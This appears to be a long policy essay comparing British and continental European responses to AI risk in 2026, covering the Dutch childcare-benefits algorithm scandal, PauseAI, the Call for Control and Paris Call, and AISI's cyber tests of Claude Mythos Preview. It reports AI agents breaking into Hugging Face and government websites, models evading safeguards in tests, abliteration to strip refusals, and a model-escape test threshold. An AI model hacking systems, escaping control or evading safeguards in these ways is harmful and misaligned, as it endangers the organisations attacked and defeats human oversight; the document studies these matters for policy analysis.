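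That list puts rights first even though one of the world's most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe was in the room. The journalist or Costa may have chosen the order, and the list doesn't show how long the leaders spent on each subject. But the account fits the moderate claim about as closely as a single meeting can, since the leaders addressed both dangers and rights came first. At Bletchley, by contrast, the British hosts had left most of those subjects off the agenda.

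Estonia and Finland made the most practical proposal about the dangers of AI, a common EU system for responding to serious incidents, which could cover an escaped AI agent as well as an ordinary failure. The Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, also told AFP before the summit that countries should invest in new technologies and not retreat from them. The summit was informal, and nobody had expected major decisions from it.

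Some leaders were not very interested. On his way in, the Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, remarked that there were far more important matters, meaning who should represent the EU in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. The Armenian site mitk.am reports the remark in a commentary that describes European capitals as paralysed, distracted and defeatist about AI. The remark is evidence against a widespread continental fear of catastrophe, but it gives little support to the usual account that continental Europeans worry more about people's rights than about extinction. Kulbergs was putting a war next to his own country ahead of any concern about AI.

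By the end of 2026, fear of losing control of AI had therefore spread unevenly. It was mainstream among the commissioners and MEPs responsible for the AI Act, who had a law to enforce and an incident to investigate. Among heads of government it was respectable enough for Hinton to be invited, but it competed for attention with investment, rights and Ukraine. The follow-up they announced was mostly economic. Von der Leyen promised a proposal on financing, and the leaders arranged to discuss AI again in February 2027, ahead of a social summit later that year on AI's effect on jobs.

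## The Netherlands, with a benefits scandal and a pause movement

A single country is a better test than Brussels of whether people who worry about rights can also worry about losing control of AI. The Netherlands is the obvious choice because an unfair algorithm contributed to the fall of its government in 2021, and in 2023 a Dutch campaigner started an international movement to pause AI development.

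### How the tax authority scored parents

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance from the tax authority. In 2013, the authority began using a "risk classification model" to help catch fraud early. The model scored applications by the risk that they were inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. Officials then investigated those with the highest scores.

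A parent's nationality affected the score. *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reports Amnesty's finding that the model used the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave people of other nationalities higher scores. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, names dual nationality as a big risk indicator, along with low income. These criteria differ, because someone with Dutch and Moroccan passports is a Dutch citizen. On either account, the tax authority treated a foreign nationality as grounds for suspicion.

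An invented example shows how much one such factor can matter. Suppose 10,000 parents apply, 1,000 of them without Dutch citizenship, and both groups make errors equally often. Officials have time to check 100 applications. If the model ignores nationality, about ten of those will come from non-Dutch parents. If it adds enough points for lacking Dutch citizenship to raise that number to 50, a non-Dutch parent has a 5 per cent chance of a check and a Dutch parent about 0.56 per cent, a ninefold difference.

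The gap can also widen by itself. Say officials find errors in a fifth of the applications they check from each group, which gives them ten non-Dutch parents and ten Dutch parents with errors. A self-learning algorithm, which adjusts to past results, could calculate from this that non-Dutch parents make errors nine times as often (10 in 1,000 against 10 in 9,000) and raise their scores further.

The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most were from low-income families, and a disproportionate number were from ethnic minorities. Many had to pay back large sums because of small paperwork mistakes. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

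The model was only part of the problem. The tax authority used it to help choose whom to check, but people decided to treat a mistake as fraud. A fairer model would have spread the false accusations more evenly without preventing them.

### A register and a supervisor

After the scandal the government set up a public register of the algorithms it uses, but most of its AI systems are missing from it. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that in October 2024 the national audit office counted 120 AI systems in regular government use and 167 in trials, and found only 5 per cent of them in the register. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office saw a push to avoid classifying systems as risky, which would spare the agencies the EU's stricter rules.

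In early 2023, the government also made the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) responsible for coordinating the supervision of algorithms and AI. A special department there publishes regular reports on the risks. Its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), for the winter of 2023/24, covers any system that affects people by automating decisions and makes no distinction between simple algorithms and complex neural networks.

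The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) devoted a chapter of its summer 2024 edition to profiling and random samples. Random checks are a remedy for the problem in the example above, because they show how common errors are in each group, not just among people the model has already flagged. Other chapters dealt with threats to democratic debate and with democratic control of AI. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) has a chapter on systemic risks, but its first key message is about the rapid spread of AI in recruitment.

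The authority has had less success in getting the government to act. In March 2026 it was "concerned about the lack of progress" on supervision and on the registration of government algorithms (MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*, 2026). Willemijn Aerdts, the junior minister for the digital economy, admitted in June that the country was in a vacuum, because parts of the AI Act already applied and the Netherlands had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce them (Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*). She had published a draft law in April to fill the gap. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, while the data protection authority would cover areas with no obvious regulator and get a board member just for AI, according to the government announcement *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels* (Rijksoverheid, 2026).

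The scandal left the Netherlands with two institutions concerned with unfair algorithms, although neither has the means or the cooperation it needs. They are evidence of real concern, but their weakness is a reason not to assume that continental countries protect rights well just because they talk about them. Britain, which dropped its exam algorithm within days, has a similar register and similar complaints that its regulators are too weak.

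### The people who want a pause

Dutch work on catastrophic risk began outside government. In 2014 Otto Barten saw a talk by the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out, for instance because AI turns against people. He was surprised to find no public debate about it, and in 2021 he founded the Existential Risk Observatory to start one. It works through media appearances, opinion articles and public debates, according to Pledge Times' *Is humanity dying out due to AI?*, a translated Dutch press article.

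PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, first called on its website for a halt to work on all systems more powerful than GPT-4, as the Future of Life Institute had done that March. Its demands have since become more detailed. Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*, a Czech report on the movement, lists an international agency, like the one for nuclear energy, that would license large training runs and approve new models before release. PauseAI would also consider limits on publishing breakthrough algorithms and on making chips, in case it becomes possible to train a superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

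By October 2026 PauseAI had groups in 17 countries. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that about 100 people a week were volunteering after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that 681 volunteered in the week Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. A march in London earlier in the year drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, and Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* called it the biggest AI protest Britain had seen.

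These figures provide little information about the Dutch. PauseAI began in the Netherlands, but its best-publicised protests have taken place elsewhere, and its chief executive is now Maxime Fournes. A few determined people can start an international organisation almost anywhere. The movement's origin is good evidence that fear of AI catastrophe isn't peculiar to Britain, but it does little to show that most Dutch people share that fear.

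### One petition, and a refusal to sign it

In June 2023 campaigners from both organisations helped launch Control AI, a petition calling on Dutch politicians to take control of AI's development, lead the way in Europe and regulate AI through EU law. It mentioned existential risk twice but did not use the word "extinction".

Marleen Stikker, the director of Waag Futurelab, a technology research organisation, agreed with 80 per cent of it but refused to sign. She objected to the term "existential risk" and to a link to PauseAI's website, where readers would find extinction discussed explicitly. She argued that there was no scientific evidence for that danger and that talk of it distracted people from disinformation and discrimination. She wanted to talk about "human rights, democracy and self-determination". The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, took a milder version of this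 view the next year. Its *In De Greep Van AI* (2024) accepted that worries about superintelligence were not entirely illegitimate in the long term, but argued that for now they mainly drew attention away from the combined effect of smaller risks.

If one looks only at activists and experts, the Netherlands has two groups that make many of the same policy demands but disagree about what the problem is. Bristow and colleagues found the same division among AI researchers, and here it lies within Dutch society rather than between Britain and the continent.

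Among politicians the two concerns overlap much more. Lodewijk Asscher, who signed the petition, had resigned as Labour leader in January 2021 over his earlier part, as minister of social affairs, in the benefits scandal. Alexandra van Huffelen, the minister who answered the petition, had previously been in charge of compensating the scandal's victims. She told parliament that the cabinet shared the petitioners' worries, according to Reformatorisch Dagblad's *Van Huffelen over petitie*.

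The overlap continued in the next parliament. Jesse Six Dijkstra belonged to New Social Contract, a party founded by Pieter Omtzigt, one of the MPs who had exposed the scandal. In his April 2024 motion, *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, 2024), he warned of cyber-sabotage, mass surveillance and large-scale disinformation, and added that people might lose control of advanced autonomous systems. In February 2026 Zwinkels, a Christian Democrat who does not campaign on AI, asked a single question about AI assistants that covered safety, privacy, human control and mental health, in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels, 2026).

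This overlap is not very surprising, since politicians have to deal with every kind of problem while campaigners can specialise. But the usual account is about countries, which politicians represent more than campaigners do. The scandal may also have made some politicians readier to believe warnings about advanced AI, because they had seen officials lose track of a much simpler system. None of them seems to have made that argument, though, so this is a guess.

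### From a joke in parliament to a plan for an institute

Dutch MPs took an early but rather general interest in AI. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the government to encourage research on AI safety and "alignment", which she defined as keeping AI in line with human norms and values. Her definition covers bias as well as loss of control. On 4 April 2023 every party group except one voted for a motion she had written with a colleague, asking for a single government vision on the potential and risks of new AI (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2023). The wording was so broad that parties could support the motion without committing to any particular policy.

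The security services were less worried about loss of control than Six Dijkstra. In a December 2024 assessment quoted in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (Nicolaï, 2026), they judged that AI capable of gaining control over people was not yet a threat to national security and that the chance of this was "very small". They expected the danger to come mostly from people misusing AI. In December 2025 ministers, relying on the same services, told parliament that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the country (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

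The government seems not to have taken up Six Dijkstra's warning. In response to another motion of his, from May 2024, ministers promised an international AI strategy, which they published in July 2026. In announcing it, the Dutch Government (2026) mentioned Europe's dependence on a few foreign suppliers, attacks by criminals and hostile states, and disinformation, but not people losing control of AI.

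Even MPs who called for work on frontier AI did not always have catastrophe in mind. In June 2026 Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the government to help create the conditions for Europe to build its own frontier models, so that access would not depend on decisions made in other countries. PauseAI members would presumably have opposed this. Laurens Dassen, who leads the small pro-European party Volt, had also complained of an "alarming lack of urgency" about AI in parliament. In July he proposed that the cabinet press for an EU summit on AI, which the cabinet had considered unnecessary (Dassen (2026), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*). EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin four months later.

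The mood changed in September. On the 10th, Chris Stoffer, who leads a small conservative Protestant party, sent the government questions about reports that AI might wipe out humanity. Aerdts (2026) replied in October, also on behalf of the justice minister, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*. Dassen then spoke almost entirely about AI in the year's main budget debate. Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* reports that the other members at first mostly joked about Prime Minister Rob Jetten's use of AI to write his social media posts. But Henri Bontenbal, the Christian Democrat leader, supported Dassen's proposal for an AI safety institute.

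On 17 September Jetten, the prime minister, also said he wanted a Dutch AI safety institute, ideally set up together with France, Britain and Germany, which already had such bodies (Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026)). He thus treated British work on AI safety as something to join. The Dutch financial markets regulator had already used that work, citing AISI's tests in a warning about cyber-attacks (AFM's *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions*).

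About a week later, after the news that OpenAI's models had tried to break into American government websites, Dassen called for a "breathing space" for models that nobody could control any longer (EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf*). That comes close to what PauseAI wants. In October he also led a motion to ban generative AI for primary school pupils, arguing that it endangers their critical thinking and creativity. A large majority supported it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer wil generatieve AI verbieden voor basisschoolleerlingen*.

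### What the votes and budgets add up to

A sceptic could say that all this amounts to two campaign groups, one persistent party leader and a few weeks of alarming news. The government's AI vision of 6 November 2026 partly supports this view. Seven weeks after Jetten had said he wanted a safety institute, his cabinet was only examining whether to create one, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026). The cabinet set aside €120 million for a European AI project meant to strengthen technology and infrastructure. IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) mentions no sum for the institute and lists cyber-attacks and disinformation as the risks the institute would look for.

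Cyber-attacks can be catastrophic, so the plan is somewhat relevant to Barten's and Meindertsma's fears. But the cabinet described its own duty differently, saying that the government "protects people's fundamental rights" and watches over public values. The specific AI restriction that won the largest majority concerned schoolchildren, and there was no comparable vote on pausing or licensing powerful models. Judged by the steps that require real commitment, the Netherlands fits the moderate claim, because concern for rights has led to a register, a supervisor and a draft law, while fear of catastrophe has so far led only to a feasibility study.

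The sceptic's case is weaker against the prime minister than against the campaigners, because Jetten leads a government and his support for an institute did not depend on the size of PauseAI's membership. He also wanted to use the UN General Assembly that month to discuss much tighter rules for AI with like-minded countries, without waiting for the United States or China. The Dutch government later signed the 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

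## The 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and Britain's absence

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. It asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI models before release. The Dutch government, Germany's chancellor and the president of the European Commission signed it. Britain, which had held the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI, did not. On the usual account of the split, Britain would have signed and the continental leaders would have stayed out.

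### What the Call asks for

The whole text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes up less than a page. The leaders mention AI's benefits briefly, then recall recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards in tests and broke into real computer systems. They insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", the same words Virkkunen used in October about the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. They make three demands:

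1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

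The leaders address the first demand to companies, although it sounds like a call for a legal duty. "Mandatory" could mean that a company's own rules always require the test, and the signatories did not promise to legislate. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, does not create a global testing regime and leaves the thresholds undefined.

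Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sets standards and sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under an AI equivalent, governments might agree in advance on a test, such as whether a model can copy itself out of a guarded computer network, and on a threshold, such as 50 successes in 100 trials. If a company reported that its new model had succeeded 60 times, inspectors would repeat the trials. If they got a similar result, the institution would call the governments to a meeting. The hard part is deciding what the governments could do at that meeting, and the Call leaves that open. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company takes on duties when its model crosses the computing threshold, without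 any meeting of governments.

The Call does not mention fundamental rights, discrimination, privacy or democracy. Its closest reference is a sentence requiring AI to comply with international law, which includes human-rights treaties. The Bletchley Declaration, a British project, mentioned human rights in its opening paragraph. The comparison is limited because the Call is much shorter and deals only with frontier models. But the leaders chose that subject freely, which is hard to reconcile with the view that continental Europe always puts rights first.

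### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the Call for Control on 21 September. The table compares them with the signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration on frontier AI that Macron brokered on 9 November. The second column is based on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
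|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway | Finland, Norway |
| Rest of the continent | Estonia, Germany, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, the European Commission | France, the Netherlands |
| Britain and Ireland | Ireland | Britain |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Canada, Japan, Sierra Leone |

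Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries, probably by counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed. France was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control, but it did sign the Paris Call. The two are easy to confuse because the Paris Call credits the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork.

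The Call did not represent the whole continent. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the first list, whereas all 27 had voted for the EU to endorse the Paris summit statement in 2025. Of the three governments that had tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, only Germany's signed. Latvia's president signed, but its prime minister showed little interest in AI at the Dublin summit.

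Many of the signatories also had no frontier developer, so they could ask for mandatory testing without burdening a national champion. Canada and Germany are partial exceptions among the signatories, since they have Cohere and Black Forest Labs. The United States, China, Britain (home of Google DeepMind) and France (home of Mistral) have some of the best-known AI developers, and none of the four signed.

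### Earlier Nordic interest in frontier AI

No Nordic country signed the Bletchley Declaration, but some people in the region were already thinking about its subject. Häggström, the Swedish mathematician, had helped Metzinger try to get long-term risks into the EU's ethics guidelines. Some time before the Call, Støre told an audience in Oslo that a government has to think about control, in the Norwegian government's *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*. His other themes were knowledge, opportunities and research. He also thanked a Professor Russell for coming, presumably Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has warned that humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI.

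Nordic ministers often had other worries. In the Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* (February 2025), the digital minister promised to uphold democratic values and basic rights. A later Norwegian government speech, *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, was about criminals who use AI for fraud and so destroy the trust on which Norwegian government depends.

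Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, appointed a group of experts to study how AI affects the balance of power between states. She thought the debate had concentrated on jobs and the economy and neglected states' sovereignty and security. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group* names an executive of the AI company NestAI as chair. The group's members include Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which had lobbied for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

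Dependence on foreign companies was another theme. Uppsala University (2026) presented a memo in August on the choices open to mid-sized economies. According to the memo, countries that adopt foreign frontier models let whoever controls those models cut off access or decide what values the systems embed, but countries that hold back may fall irreversibly behind. It recommends that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own competitive models. In the Association of Nordic Engineers' *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), Eirik Mofoss doubted that any single Nordic country could build a global frontier laboratory, but thought the region's high trust in institutions gave it some influence.

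Nordic interest in powerful AI therefore predates the Call, but much of it was about security, dependence and trust, and losing control of AI was only one of several concerns. Sweden, where public debate had rarely covered long-term dangers, was the only Nordic state missing from the first list.

### Burnham's "sweet spot"

Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, was in New York that week for his first speech to the UN General Assembly and his first meeting with Trump. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that he wanted to assure Trump that Britain would seek a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI's benefits without more guardrails. He also offered Britain as an "honest broker" between countries.

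A few hours before Burnham spoke on 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Burnham nevertheless proposed a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. According to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he said that warnings of an existential risk must be heeded, and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek agreement. He described Norway's proposal as a welcome initiative that the British plan would bring together with others, but he did not sign it.

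Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister under Starmer, thought Britain should have signed and called the signatories its "natural allies". He believed the government wanted to stay "in lock step" with Washington partly because AISI gave Britain access to American models, but he saw no conflict between that and signing. Britain and the United States already tested models before release, though voluntarily. Jones thought they could agree to make this testing mandatory for frontier models, as long as the rules did not put some companies or countries at a disadvantage or add a lot of new paperwork. He thought Britain could sign first and then offer to negotiate the details with Washington.

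This is the best explanation on record for the British government's hesitation, but it comes from a former minister guessing at his successors' motives. The Cabinet Office had given no reason when Nation.Cymru published its article. Close American allies could sign, as Canada and Australia did, but AISI's access to American models sets Britain apart from those two countries.

Britain's past statements make its absence harder to explain by anything except diplomacy. In February 2025 Downing Street refused to sign the Paris summit statement partly because it neglected national security, and a spokesman told The Independent that Britain had always wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset". The Call deals almost entirely with these concerns. It is also more specific than the Paris statement about global governance, the other subject that Downing Street thought the statement handled inadequately.

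Burnham argued that rules that leave out the United States and China would miss most of the companies that build frontier models, and that a broker who has signed one side's text may find it harder to bring in the other side. The G20 includes both countries, but it normally works by consensus, so Trump could block whatever Britain proposes there.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on the risks of more autonomous or misaligned systems, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard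 format so that people can compare them.

The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The commitment covers only models "within their control", so it does not apply to copies that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. The text mentions abliteration, a way of altering such a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but the companies only acknowledge the danger. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

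The company signatures show that opinion had shifted. Hugging Face signed, although in 2025 it had compared loss of control to science fiction. So did Domyn, whose head had called Coxon's extinction warning ridiculous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but Google and Meta did not.

Macron's priorities had changed too. Twenty-one months earlier, his AI Action Summit had closed with a statement on inclusion and sustainability. The Paris Call still says AI should be widely available, but most of it concerns safety and security, and it has no passage on fundamental rights. When Macron received Pope Leo XIV in Paris, he also called for an international organisation to keep the most powerful models from ending up with a few companies or countries, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej. Olivier Faure, the leader of the French Socialists, proposed a public body to test AI systems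 before they go on sale.

Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, the Paris centre that had helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The text supports that complaint, because developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing arrangements. The declaration also sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the Élysée's announcement.

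CeSIA had wanted something much stricter. ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional* (2025) describes how CeSIA's director, Charbel Segerie, presented the Red Lines appeal. The coalition behind the appeal wanted developers to prove their systems safe before selling them, as makers of medicines must. A declaration that OpenAI and Microsoft were willing to sign was unlikely to include that requirement. But CeSIA's complaint shows that some continental critics think their governments are doing too little about catastrophe.

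### Whether Britain signed in Paris

Accounts differ on whether Britain signed. The Dutch government lists nine signatories, including Britain, while Stanciuc names six, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Burnham took part remotely, and Libnanews, which draws on Downing Street's account of the meeting, mentions his offer of AISI's expertise but no signature. Britain probably did sign, since the Dutch list comes from a signatory government and is the better evidence, though it might include countries that only attended.

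The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. If Britain did, the two countries parted ways, which did not happen at the earlier summits. That would mean Britain could act without the United States on AI safety, at least when the commitments were mild.

The Paris Call was milder than the Call for Control in two ways that could have mattered to Burnham. It does not use the word "mandatory" about testing, and it works through existing networks, whereas the Call for Control proposes a new institution. It refers to safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, which lets each country keep its own system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The timing was also easier, since Burnham no longer had a first meeting with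 Trump ahead of him.

Three days later, Britain made a separate agreement with Norway, one of the Call's two sponsors. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed to explore cooperation between AISI and a Norwegian body, AI Norway, on testing, evaluation and security. They also wanted to find ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce each other internationally. The statement also covers computing and defence, and creates no legal obligations. It suggests that the disagreement over the Call had not damaged relations between the two governments.

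### Burnham's warning of 30 November

Burnham sounded much more alarmed by the end of the month. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, that the world was at a "tipping point" with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people taking part. The prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", he said, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's site, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Sunak had been much calmer about existential risk in 2023.

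Some of the alarm came from AISI, which had briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a letter that he asked it to publish. He told the MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the previous weekend. A cyber-attack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he said the attackers had used AI tools.

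10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails on which he wanted international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

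Burnham hopes the G20 countries will adopt these ideas as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. Before then, AISI is to publish details of possible international standards for the G20 to discuss.

The first three guardrails closely resemble what Stubb and Støre had asked for in September. The main differences are that Burnham did not call for mandatory testing or propose a new institution. Britain does not appear to have signed the Call since September, and Downing Street's announcement does not mention it.

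Britain's spending suggests that its concern about catastrophe is serious. By the time of the speech, the government had set aside another £500 million for cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, although the announcement does not specify how much is for testing. AISI already had about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year.

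### Mandatory and voluntary testing

The warning did not change how Britain deals with developers. Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did promise a law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would protect possible victims of AI-enabled attacks, but it would not require anyone to test a model.

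In the same autumn, a British prime minister and a group of continental leaders feared much the same thing, but only the continental leaders asked for mandatory testing. This supports the claim that Britain and continental Europe differ mostly in what they do about similar fears.

The contrast is less sharp because the EU's members were asking for something their own law already contained. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. Norway is outside the EU, but *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*, from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, notes that the Act is set to become Norwegian law too. For these countries, the Call was mainly an attempt to get others to adopt a rule they had or expected to have.

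Voluntary testing is also British government policy, but not a settled preference in Britain. Officials had warned AI companies in September that ministers might legislate to ensure transparency about new models. A Commons committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October, where topics would include whether the law should require independent safety tests. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, went well beyond the Call by seeking an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a global treaty to pause work on superintelligence.

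One objection on the continent was that governments should use the laws they already have. Matthias Spielkamp heads AlgorithmWatch, the German group for which Marsh criticised the Bletchley summit. He welcomed the wish to protect society, but argued that people were losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said the EU and the United States should instead enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

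Spielkamp has a point about the Commission, whose president signed a call for new oversight seven weeks after her officials gained the power to fine AI developers. But it is unclear whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents, and enforcing it would do little for Kenya or Singapore, which signed the Call but cannot use EU law.

### Lasting concern, or a reaction to the summer

The leaders who signed the Call linked it to recent events. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Meta had by then joined OpenAI and Anthropic in revealing that its models had hacked other organisations during testing. The Call came less than two weeks after Coxon's warning, and in that time the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Støre told the newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from people in AI companies.

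The previous year's Global Call for AI Red Lines, also launched during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, asked governments for a binding agreement. Its supporters included Nobel laureates, former politicians and AI company employees. Twelve months later, 20 governments and the Commission signed a much weaker text on a similar subject. The arguments had hardly changed, but models had since broken into real organisations, and those incidents are the most likely reason that heads of government took an interest.

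The concern is still substantive, because continental officials and campaigners had already done preparatory work, parts of which do not depend on the news. The AI Act's duties on the most powerful models were already law. On the day of the Call, the UN also released a brief by its new scientific panel on AI about loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Von der Leyen had proposed a panel of roughly this kind in 2023. In November, Finland and Estonia, both signatories, proposed a common EU incident system that would put part of the Call's second demand into practice.

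The same doubt applies to Burnham's concern. In September he tried not to sound like a "doom monger", but ten weeks later, after a briefing from AISI and an attack on a government department, he was warning of a tipping point. Britain has had an institute studying these dangers since 2023, so it had less excuse to be surprised. The order in which British and continental leaders ranked the dangers of AI in late 2026 may therefore owe more to that year's events than to lasting differences between them. That weakens the moderate claim. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Norway's minister spoke of basic rights and France made inclusion and sustainability the theme, but France, Norway and the Commission all later signed texts that put control of frontier models first.

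## Who could test Claude Mythos, London or Brussels

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at hacking. The European Commission was also asking for access that spring, but did not get it. This is the best evidence that Britain takes catastrophic risk more seriously than the continent does, because testing such a model requires staff, money and the developer's trust, which a government cannot acquire in the few weeks after a scare.

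### What AISI measured

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public. According to ZDFheute's *Neues KI‑Modell*, the company claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. It gave early access to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft so they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools.

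*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of exercise that the AI Security Institute (AISI) used. In the first, a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

The second exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but one complete run is enough to show that it can finish the attack.

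The tests were easier than a real attack because the testers told the model what to do and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed a separate simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These tests covered misuse and did not examine whether the model would escape human control.

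The result worried the British government partly because of how fast models were improving. Its open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*, reported AISI's estimate that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. That amounts to eightfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* gives AISI's February estimate as 4.7 months and notes that Mythos Preview then beat that trend, though this may have been a one-off jump.

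### Five months of asking in Brussels

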